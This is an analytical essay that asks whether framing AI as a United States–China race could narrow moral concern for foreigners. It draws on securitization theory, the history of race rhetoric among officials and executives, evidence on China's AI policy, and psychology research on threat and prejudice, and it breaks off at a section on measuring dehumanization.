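# Would a United States–China AI race narrow moral concern for foreigners?

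## What does it mean to treat AI as a security contest between states?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Politicians and executives, above all in the United States, often describe this as a race between the two countries that one side must win. Some go further and tie the outcome to national survival. In earlier struggles for survival, governments interned foreigners and residents with family ties to the enemy, shut them out, and let others speak of them as less than human. The worry is that an AI race would shrink moral concern, the weight that a person or a policy gives to the interests of others for their own sake, in the same way. That may not happen, since the contest has so far been mostly over chips, models and markets, and the two countries are not at war. Much depends on how a technology comes to be treated as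 a question of survival, which political scientists have a theory to explain.

### The five parts of a security claim

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization occurs when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's short guide *Key Concept* (2025) explains its five parts: an actor who makes the claim, a thing to protect, an existential threat to it, an audience, and emergency measures.

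A good test case is a remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At an event hosted by the news outlet Breitbart in September 2026, he said that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

The actor has to be someone with authority, and a Treasury Secretary qualifies. The thing to protect, which theorists call the referent object, is "us", the United States, though the Secretary doesn't specify whether the country would lose its wealth, its military position or its form of government. The existential threat is a China well ahead in AI. "Nothing else would matter" closely follows the theory. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) describes a security problem as one that a state must deal with before all others, because if the state ceases to exist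 as a sovereign unit "all other questions will become irrelevant".

The audience is harder to identify. Bessent spoke to a friendly room, but the people who could act on the claim are in Congress and state governments, and the two have responded differently. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both worried about advanced American technology reaching China, as IANS reported in *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). State lawmakers have been less receptive. President Trump has aimed warnings like Bessent's at people who want to slow data center construction, but ChinaTechNews.com described states introducing restrictions on data centers at a record pace over electricity costs, water and noise.

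*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers one explanation for the difference. The paper applies securitization theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. It argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. Few voters have experience of Chinese military AI, while many pay an electricity bill. This one contrast is consistent with the argument but hardly proves it.

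The remaining element is emergency measures, which Bessent's remark does not propose but others have. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to speed up AGI development, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the recommendation in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as an example of what security language can make thinkable. Bessent's remark by itself is only what the theorists call a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional action.

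The theory is weak on how to tell whether an audience has accepted a security claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, notes that the theory's founders said little about the audience and left the signs of acceptance vague. A security policy can also go ahead while much of the public remains unpersuaded. The review describes a case in which two audiences disagreed. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough.

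The theory describes how people come to accept a threat, but it does not settle whether the threat is real. E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* uses the example of the Islamic State group. Theorists who say that European leaders securitized the group do not deny that it existed or organized attacks. Bessent could therefore be right about China and still be making a securitizing move. Calling the AI race securitized does not accuse anyone of inventing the threat or acting in bad faith. Even proof that the Chinese government poses a real danger would not settle how Americans ought to treat a Chinese graduate student.

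### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Security language can be threat-based or risk-based. In threat-based framing, speakers name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional measures, such as secrecy or action free of the usual constraints. In risk-based framing, they describe diffuse dangers with no enemy behind them and call for precaution and regulation. In normal politics, people make no security claim and treat the issue as something to govern, trading one good against another.

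All three can appear in a single document. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by two committee chairmen on Chinese open-weight models, AI systems that anyone can download and run. One finding is that American firms adopt the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, which is normal politics, a buyer weighing price against quality. Another is that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is a risk whoever built them. A third is that Beijing deliberately distributes the models to make the world dependent on it, which introduces an adversary with a plan. Which finding a reader takes away matters because better testing would address the second but not the third.

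Calling AI development a "race" does not by itself frame the other state as a threat, since companies can also race for customers. Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, separate "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". In their account, only the last two present the other state as an external threat large enough to require exceptional measures. In practice the distinction is hard to maintain, because saying that one side *must* win a race already implies that losing would be intolerable. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policy choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions about national survival. Some politicians resist that choice. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the country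 can strengthen AI safety without losing to China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to measuring how common each style is. They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, individual experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using qualitative analysis software, they tagged passages with thirty codes, some drawn from securitization theory and some added after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

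"Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Texts in the threat-based style also use the word "risk" constantly, so the three-to-one ratio of "risk" to "threat" doesn't show that risk-based framing is three times as common. The word pairings are more informative. "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times and alongside "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared alongside "adversary" 18 times.

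Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two distinct styles in the government texts. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codes and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts contained no security framing.

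It is less certain why the styles differ. The paper's main explanation is that defense and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, while civilian departments manage risks. The paper also considers the party in power, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. It describes its evidence as too thin to decide, and one Trump order from December 2020 leaned toward the risk-based style.

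The study covers texts chosen for their relevance and influence, so its counts do not estimate how Americans in general talk about AI, and a long report adds far more to the totals than a one-sentence statement. The coding records what speakers said, not whether anyone believed them. A different selection of texts also gives a different picture. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms cluster together in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" was the most connected term, and "safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability", engineering terms one would expect in rules for AI products. In the Chinese texts, a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and its closest neighbor was "stability". When Chinese officials appear in translation to talk about AI "security", they may therefore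 mean something nearer to product safety, or both at once.

The texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded also stop in 2024, but threat-based language has persisted since. In June 2026, Quaggin reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that American officials were casting the United States as the superhero of the contest and China as its villain.

### When the thing to protect is humanity

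Macrosecuritization means presenting something as a threat to all of humanity rather than to one state, so these security claims have no foreign enemy. The best-known AI example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published in 2023, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the scientific and technical texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded were of this type. One exception was a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China. The "free world" is larger than one state, but it excludes a billion people.

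The difference matters considerably for moral concern, because if the aim is to protect humanity, Chinese lives count too. The rivalry itself can even become the danger. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned CBS News that the two countries' race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

Claims of this kind have a poor record, though. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, repeat their school's explanation that states can easily cast one another as threats but struggle to find an audience for a threat to the whole world. Many people have tried to present nuclear weapons and climate change as such threats, but according to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), none has yet succeeded.

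A measure taken purely out of national self-interest can also make other countries safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a United States that fears AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, and so requires safeguards from developers and stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They argue that the danger a government has in mind matters, because a government that fears the technology has much more room to cooperate with a rival than one that fears the rival.

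### What narrowed concern would look like

Securitization theory does not require anyone to dislike a foreign people. Wæver quotes Rousseau's view that war is a relation between states and that individuals are enemies "only by accident". The two House chairmen make the same distinction at the start of their foreword, where they name the Chinese Communist Party and the state it runs as the adversary. Ordinary listeners and some officials may not make it. E-IR recounts that during the war on terror, people who looked Arab came under suspicion, and surveillance of Muslim communities grew, on the presumption that anyone who fit the profile might have a link to terrorism. This is spillover prejudice, in which hostility toward a foreign state (or, in this case, a foreign armed group) extends to its citizens, to fellow citizens of that ancestry, or to people whom others mistake for them.

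Whether the AI race narrows moral concern for foreigners is a factual question, but the phrase "narrowed concern" is too vague to answer it because it covers at least four things that one can observe separately.

| Level | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Colder attitudes to a people | Americans rate Chinese people less warmly than before, or the reverse | A worse opinion of the other government |
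| Dehumanization | People rate or describe the group as less than fully human | Dislike, anger or distrust |
| Category-based exclusion | A law, employer or university turns people away for their nationality or ancestry | A ban on a product, or a penalty for one person's conduct |
| Less weight on foreign lives and welfare in policy | A government accepts more harm to foreigners for the same benefit at home | A budget cut that hits citizens and foreigners alike |

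None of these implies the next. People dislike plenty of others whose humanity they never doubt, so a fall in warmth is no evidence of dehumanization. Warmth does not rule out dehumanization either, since someone may feel kindly toward a group and still think of its members as children.

Public hostility toward foreigners does not establish that a state excludes them, because the public does not write visa rules. Blair's vote in Parliament shows that a policy can go ahead without public support, and a legislature may also do nothing when the public is hostile. An official who bars every national of a country may feel no hostility and just think that checking people one by one costs too much. The rule is still category-based exclusion, and it harms the people it keeps out as much as a rule made out of hostility would.

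Excluding foreigners also does not show how a government values their lives. A country could close its laboratories to Chinese researchers and still share medicines with China or warn Beijing about a dangerous flaw in an AI system. Conversely, limits on chip sales, of the kind Scott and Warren discussed, exclude no one by nationality but may leave a hospital in Chengdu with worse tools, and it is possible that nobody in Washington weighed that harm.

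All four levels also need a baseline. Most people care more about their compatriots than about strangers abroad, even in calm years, so low concern for foreigners does not by itself show that concern has narrowed. If Americans rate Chinese people at 40 on a scale of 100, the rating is hard to interpret without comparing it to an earlier survey or to the answers of similar people who never heard AI described as a race.

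## Who describes AI as a race with China, and how far is it one?

When Treasury Secretary Bessent warned about China pulling away, he was repeating an idea that had circulated in Washington for nine years. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans in technology and defense reacted quickly. A sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, from the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, put the coming contest on a par with the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a longer study that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and two others.

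Technology executives quickly began using the idea. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to senators after a scandal over users' data, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Heeks and He trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an article *Wired* published that October, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".

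### From the 2021 commission to the 2026 summit

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave official standing to the idea of an AI race with China. The commissioners, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in their 2021 final report that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

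On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Earlier restrictions had named particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new ones as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power that any developer of leading AI systems needs. People disagreed at the time about their purpose, and *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) sets out both views. The Commerce Department pointed to the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". A chip industry expert told *The New York Times* that such rules would have sounded like "an act of war" five years earlier.

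ChatGPT's release the following month brought the argument to a wider audience. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Industry witnesses introduced the theme, and several senators then adopted it.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The same day, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to its American rivals with a small fraction of the computing power people assumed those rivals used. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader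 in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI. In July the administration wrote in the first line of its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

By then "race" had come to mean something different. Many of Biden's officials had worried about which country would reach AGI first, so they tried to keep chips out of China. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World (2025), the administration's priority was to export that stack, which includes American chips, data storage and models. On this view, selling chips to China can count as winning. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI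 chips, could sell its H200, a powerful but not top-end chip, to approved Chinese customers.

The race language was no milder in autumn 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026) told Canadian readers that pageantry could not hide an "arms race towards global AI dominance". Americans were arguing that month about whether to slow AI development, and Chinese experts said in a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that both camps wanted to hold China back (*US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, 2026). The two governments nonetheless agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

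### The case that the race is real

The most ambitious argument for racing rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* explains. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning from its supporters' own writings, and it goes roughly like this:

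1. At some point AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Progress speeds up, and even a small lead grows until no rival can close it.
2. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and missile defenses good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
3. The leader can then stop every other country's AI program, by threat or by force, at little cost to itself.

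The best-known statement of the view that AI is a race with China is Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and become a formidable competitor, and he called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, which it couldn't do with a rival close behind.

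Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to offer Beijing a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's affairs if China promised not to build superintelligence itself. So the essay gives some weight to Chinese welfare, but ordinary Chinese people would receive those benefits only if their government accepted American terms.

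Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a related proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called it an "entente strategy" and credited a draft from the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would build up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries access to AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a militarily superior coalition. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. After R1 appeared, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic then published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* in May 2026. *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026), a blog commentary, discussed it alongside a manifesto from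 the military software company Palantir.

One can also believe in the contest without believing in superintelligence. Kot starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another state less safe. AI makes the dilemma worse because the same chips can train a chatbot or help design a missile, and an outsider can't easily tell which. In Kot's account, China's political system makes it even harder to tell, because the Party has a strong hold on private firms and Xi has pushed civilian and military industry closer together. American officials used to approve sales to civilian buyers and refuse sales to military ones. As they lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they began restricting sales to the whole country.

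This reasonably explains how a government with limited information came to restrict chips. It is also the reasoning most likely to harm individuals, because an official who can't tell a civilian laboratory from a military one may decide that the people who work there can't be told apart either, and exclude engineers as a group.

### Would the winner's lead last?

Critics of the decisive-advantage argument doubt that a lead would be large or lasting enough to be decisive. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare say knowledge about AI leaks constantly and the contest has no finish line.

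The recent record fits this picture fairly well. According to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Volz and Metz reported in September 2026 that Western experts generally put the best American models about six months ahead (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*).

That evidence is less damaging than it looks, because Aschenbrenner's claim is about what happens after AI takes over AI research, when six months might be a very long time. We can't infer much about that period from gaps measured before it. Rendall and his co-authors, who oppose racing, think the early stages of that process are arguably already visible in how much AI companies now rely on AI coding agents. There is therefore less reason now than in 2024 to dismiss the argument for depending on a remote technology.

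Critics have better objections to racing as a policy. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to stand by while the United States comes close to being able to disarm it. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, which the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. And an American monopoly on superintelligence, meant to stop a Chinese dictator, could just as easily help an American one. Even if these objections are right, the prize could still be enormous, and its size is what makes people afraid of losing.

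### Who gains from the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most prominent critic of the race story. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he accepts as plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he rejects the claim that China is racing for such an advantage. Rendall and his co-authors quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

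*When the Chips Are Down* is about who those actors are and what they wanted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article documents a wide range of things people attached it to.

| Who | What they say beating China requires | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defense contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir |
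| OpenAI | More data centers, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data | Cheaper growth and a large customer |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | No California law requiring safety tests | Fewer costs for AI companies |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips for China | Chip sales |

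Aschenbrenner belongs on the list too. Shortly after the essay came out, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

As the table shows, Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke the contest with China but reach opposite conclusions about chips. The theme has also spread to local disputes. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" and mentioned a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind opposition to data centers.

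None of this shows that the speakers are wrong. Transformer's author allows that some of them sincerely believe what they say, and people can be right about a danger they profit from. The author also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, financed two of the research institutes that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. If financial interests were enough to discredit an argument, they would discredit most people on every side of this debate.

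### What China is doing

China's policies and actions show little sign of a race to AGI. Its main statement of AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an aging population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does, but says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need, and The Wire China found no sign of a Manhattan-type project.

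Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were "running several different AI races", in areas such as model efficiency. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* and says that American companies are the ones racing.

Chinese laboratories complicate this account, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. But these laboratories have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan's testimony cites press reports that Alibaba would spend more than the $50 billion it had planned, and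 that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. Comparing one company with a group exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large.

China's armed forces also want AI. Heeks and He describe a shift in the People's Liberation Army toward "intelligentized warfare" and report that Chinese military experts call AI capabilities "a focal point in major power competition".

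Chinese officials have also treated AI as a security matter at home. Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government did this largely to mobilize domestic audiences, including local officials, companies and the public. If he is right, the security talk may be partly a way to get provincial governments to spend money, and it need not mean that Beijing is preparing for a confrontation with the United States. Heeks and He also quote Zeng's 2022 judgment that existing analyses "vastly exaggerate" both China's progress in AI and the threat it poses. The claim about progress looks weaker now, given R1 and a gap of about six months. The threat may still have been exaggerated, since a country can have excellent models without planning to dominate anyone.

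In autumn 2026 informed observers still gave different answers. Volz and Metz wrote that both sides see the AI race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that both governments consider AI critical to their competitiveness. Yet in October Rendall and his co-authors found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. These statements are compatible, because a government can think that AI will decide which country is stronger in 2040 and still put its money into factories and robots rather than into trying to reach AGI first.

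*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, similarly argues that the competition is real but the story of a race to AGI is incomplete. That seems about right. The two countries are openly competing for markets, chips and military strength. The public evidence for a race to superintelligence is mostly American, but Beijing would be unlikely to announce a secret program in a five-year plan, and governments change their plans.

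Talk of a race could also cause one, because officials in Beijing who would rather not race may conclude that they have no choice. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

### How officials and the public read DeepSeek

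Most of the evidence so far comes from governments and companies. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) asked whether other people talk the same way. They compared four sets of texts about DeepSeek from the months after R1's release: US government documents, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, the American forum Reddit, and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers.

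The clearest contrast was over the H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek had used. Nvidia had made it less powerful than its other chips so that it could be sold in China under the export controls. American official texts treated chip controls as a way to restrict China, but one with gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. By contrast, writers for Xinhuanet said that the United States had tried to strangle Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold Chinese AI back.

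Official writers on each side described a national struggle, while many enthusiasts on the forums discussed investments and engineering. Reddit users connected the chip to Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion in a day. On Zhihu, engineers cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder also describe a loop in which officials restrict chips, Nvidia makes a weaker one, a Chinese laboratory does well with it, and officials take that as proof that more restrictions are needed. Similarly, R1 seemed to show that a good model needed less computing power than people had thought, yet American officials responded by calling for data centers to be built faster, so belief in the race can survive evidence that points either way.

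The study suggests that people can follow the contest closely without adopting their government's version of it, which bears on whether an audience has accepted the security claim. But Reddit and Zhihu users who discuss AI models are younger and more technical than most people in their countries, and people post what they think others will reward. Liu and Widder also summarized the dominant theme in each set of texts, which can hide a hostile minority. And they studied talk about a company and its chips, so a user's jokes about Nvidia's stock don't show whether that user wants Chinese students to go home.

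### Is the language of the race racial?

Most of the speakers discussed here name a state, a party or a company as the rival. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, draws on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to argue that race in the sense of ethnicity is also involved.

One argument is that talk of an AI arms race borrows from the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which East and West are separate cultures that must oppose each other. A treaty or a change of leader might end a quarrel between governments, but if the quarrel is seen as one between civilizations, cooperation looks naive and everyone in the other civilization is an opponent.

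The other claim, made by McInerney, is that two older images of Asians have merged in the AI race. "Yellow Peril" was the fear among Europeans and Americans that people from East Asia would overrun them. "Techno-Orientalism" is the habit of imagining Asia as technologically advanced but cold and machine-like. McInerney calls the result Yellow Techno-Peril, a fear that China will use AI to overrun or control the West. The machine-like image comes closest to dehumanization, since it portrays Chinese engineers as interchangeable parts of a state machine.

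Her texts include the National Security Commission's 2021 report, in which the commission insisted that the United States "must win" and warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Neither quotation refers to anyone's race, and an American commission could have written the same warning about the Soviet Union in 1960. Aschenbrenner's "free world" and Amodei's coalition of democracies also divide the world by political system, and both would include Taiwan and Japan on the friendly side. Evidence for a civilizational theme is easier to find. In the Senate hearings, for instance, speakers contrasted American values with AI that must "reinforce the core values" of the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese system. Even there, they directed their suspicion at a party and its system.

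McInerney argues that even without a slur, a phrase can call up an old fear in readers who already know it, whatever the writer intended. A warning that China will "overtake" or "dominate" might remind one American of 1957 and another of a century of anti-Chinese propaganda. This is plausible, since American fears of Chinese people are much older than AI. But it is hard to test by reading, because a scholar who knows the history well will notice echoes that most readers miss.

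Like a word count, a close reading shows what people wrote but not what readers made of it. It also cannot separate the effects of race framing from those of everything else Americans heard about China in those years, including a pandemic, a trade war and a spy balloon. After reading the commission's report, one person could want a larger research budget and another could distrust a Chinese neighbor. Researchers have to ask readers to find out how common each response is.

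## Does feeling threatened make people care less about outsiders?

Psychologists have spent decades asking people how they feel about groups they see as dangerous. Most of this research concerns immigrants, Muslims or Arabs, though some experiments have used China as the threat. It is only indirect evidence about the effects of the AI race, but it gives a fair idea of how large an effect to expect and what kinds of threat produce one.

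### From threat to hostility

Much of the work builds on intergroup threat theory, which the psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan set out in 2000. The theory distinguishes realistic threats to a group's safety, power or wealth from symbolic threats to its values, identity or way of life. An American who expects Chinese AI to win battles or take over export markets perceives a realistic threat, while one who expects the world's chatbots to repeat the Communist Party's version of history perceives a symbolic one. Because only the perception of threat matters in the theory, a mistaken fear should affect people as much as a justified one.

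People feel a realistic threat when they believe another group wants something and can take it. Good news for that group then seems like bad news for their own. They become afraid or angry and support measures that weaken the group or keep it away. People feel a symbolic threat when they conclude that another group lives by the wrong values, even if the two aren't competing for resources. They see the group's growing influence as a kind of moral decline and want less to do with its members.

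Godefroidt (2022), in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, describes research in which angry people favored retaliation, such as military action, while frightened people favored precautions, such as deporting immigrants or ethnic profiling. If the same is true of the AI race, Chinese graduate students in America are at greater risk from public fear than from public anger.

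Spillover prejudice matters most here, and the theory gives reasons to expect it but doesn't make it inevitable. The theory does not explain well where the sense of threat comes from, according to *Group position and the genesis of threat*, a paper for an August 2026 conference. Securitization theory provides part of the explanation, since officials and executives can tell people that a group is dangerous.

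### How large is the effect?

*Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006) pooled results from 95 samples. All five kinds of threat it analyzed, including realistic and symbolic threats, were associated with more negative attitudes toward the outgroup.

Much of the evidence is correlational. People who say a group threatens them also tend to say they dislike it, but the dislike may have come first. Someone who already looks down on a group may come to see it as dangerous, perhaps because danger is a more respectable reason for hostility than contempt. Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, describe a Portuguese study consistent with this order. People who attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to Turks also saw Turkey as a threat to their values and opposed letting it join the European Union.

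Experiments can settle whether threat comes before prejudice, because researchers decide at random who hears about a threat. Students who read that an immigrant group endangers both their country's resources and its values judge the group more harshly than students who read no such claim. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* reports an experiment with 611 undergraduates in the country of Georgia that measured prejudice by how much social distance the students wanted from a group. The results supported the theory, but the strength of the effect depended on how religious the students were. Experiments like these show that a threat can produce prejudice within minutes, but they are less informative about whether the prejudice lasts a month.

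Researchers can test the effect of threat outside the laboratory by studying terrorism. Godefroidt assembled the largest collection of results, covering 326 studies from 1985 to 2020 with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. The average correlation between terrorism and hostility toward outsiders was small, at 0.126 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If researchers randomly paired people who had been exposed to a terrorist threat with an equal number who had not, a correlation of that size would make the exposed person the more hostile of the two in about 57 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if terrorism made no difference.

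Results also vary widely around the average. Effects were stronger in studies of Islamist violence, in studies conducted in the United States or Israel, and in studies that surveyed people at a single point in time. Single surveys are the design least able to rule out that the dislike came first. Several studies of particular attacks found no effect. Hardly any studies looked at attackers who were not Muslim, so the average mostly describes how Western publics react to Muslim attackers.

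The effect still appears in studies with better designs, however. In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez updated the collection for Western democracies and classified 837 estimates by method. About 20 percent came from randomized experiments and 42 percent from natural experiments, such as comparing people interviewed just before and just after an attack. The rest were correlational. They also tested the popular idea that the public has become used to terrorism, and found no significant decline in its effects over two decades. For example, support for restrictive security and immigration policies rose by similar amounts after the 2017 and 2019 attacks near London Bridge.

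So threats do cause hostility, but usually only a little. Two other large reviews suggest that hostility also depends on what people are judging. *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* combined 155 articles covering roughly 350,000 respondents. More media attention to minorities was associated with slightly more negative attitudes toward immigration, but not toward the minorities themselves. Heavy coverage of a Chinese threat might therefore make Americans want stricter visa rules without making them like Chinese people any less.

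The other review, by Weber, Stoop and colleagues (2024), covers 83 studies in which researchers varied the characteristics of migrants and asked people to judge them. People preferred migrants whose occupation, education or language skills would help the economy. A Chinese AI engineer should do very well by that standard. But in a technology race, the skill that makes the engineer useful also makes the engineer look dangerous, and it is hard to predict whether people would give more weight to the usefulness or the danger.

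### Measuring dehumanization

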